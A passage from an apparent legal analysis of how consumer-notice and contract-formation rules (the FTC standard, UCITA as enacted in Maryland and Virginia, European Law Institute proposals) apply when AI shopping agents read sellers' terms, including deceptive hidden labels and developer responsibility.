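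The reverse case is the earlier banner with matching buttons and a misleading hidden label on Decline. Sighted visitors see a fair choice, but California's ban on misleading statements could still cover the label because blind consumers would hear it through a screen reader. Applying the ban to protect those consumers would also benefit the agent.

### Whose attention should count

One argument for judging notice by the human user is that the human pays. The FTC's definition refers to ordinary consumers, and so does the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a set of principles from the American Law Institute that Weise defends. Under the Restatement, whether notice was reasonable depends partly on how consumers ordinarily behave. In Europe, the European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* includes the principle that businesses must still inform consumers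 before a contract when software does the shopping. A seller couldn't drop a warning because it expected fewer human visitors. But under this approach, a red notice can satisfy the rule without informing a buyer who never opens the page.

Under Maryland's version of UCITA, people are bound by what their chosen electronic agent does, even if no individual knew about it (Maryland Code, *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-107*). It therefore makes sense to judge whether a term was conspicuous by what the agent could read before it clicked. UCITA already applies a similar test to the opportunity to review a term. An agent can agree to a term only after having that opportunity, according to the Maryland Code's *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-112*. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-501.13:1. Opportunity to review* (2022) provides that the opportunity exists only if a reasonably configured agent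 could react to the term.

This protects a user whose agent received an unreadable notice, but not one whose agent read the notice and ignored it. The Maryland Code's *Section 22-206* (2023) lets courts grant relief for "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like" in contracts between two electronic agents. A deceptive hidden label might qualify, but a fee stated in plain text probably wouldn't.

The European Law Institute's project comes closest to protecting both human readers and AI agents. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023), a set of slides about the project, lists protecting digital assistants from manipulation as a separate principle. It also proposes that traders must not design their sites to prevent consumers from using such assistants. Traders would still have a duty to inform consumers, so faint print and deceptive hidden labels would both be unacceptable. These are proposals,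 however, and a site can't check how its notices appear in every agent's input.

The developer of an AI agent can check whether its software deletes a fee notice that the seller displayed properly. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* describes the European Law Institute's final model rules, which include design requirements for the assistants themselves. Such a requirement could make the developer responsible if its software deletes the notice.
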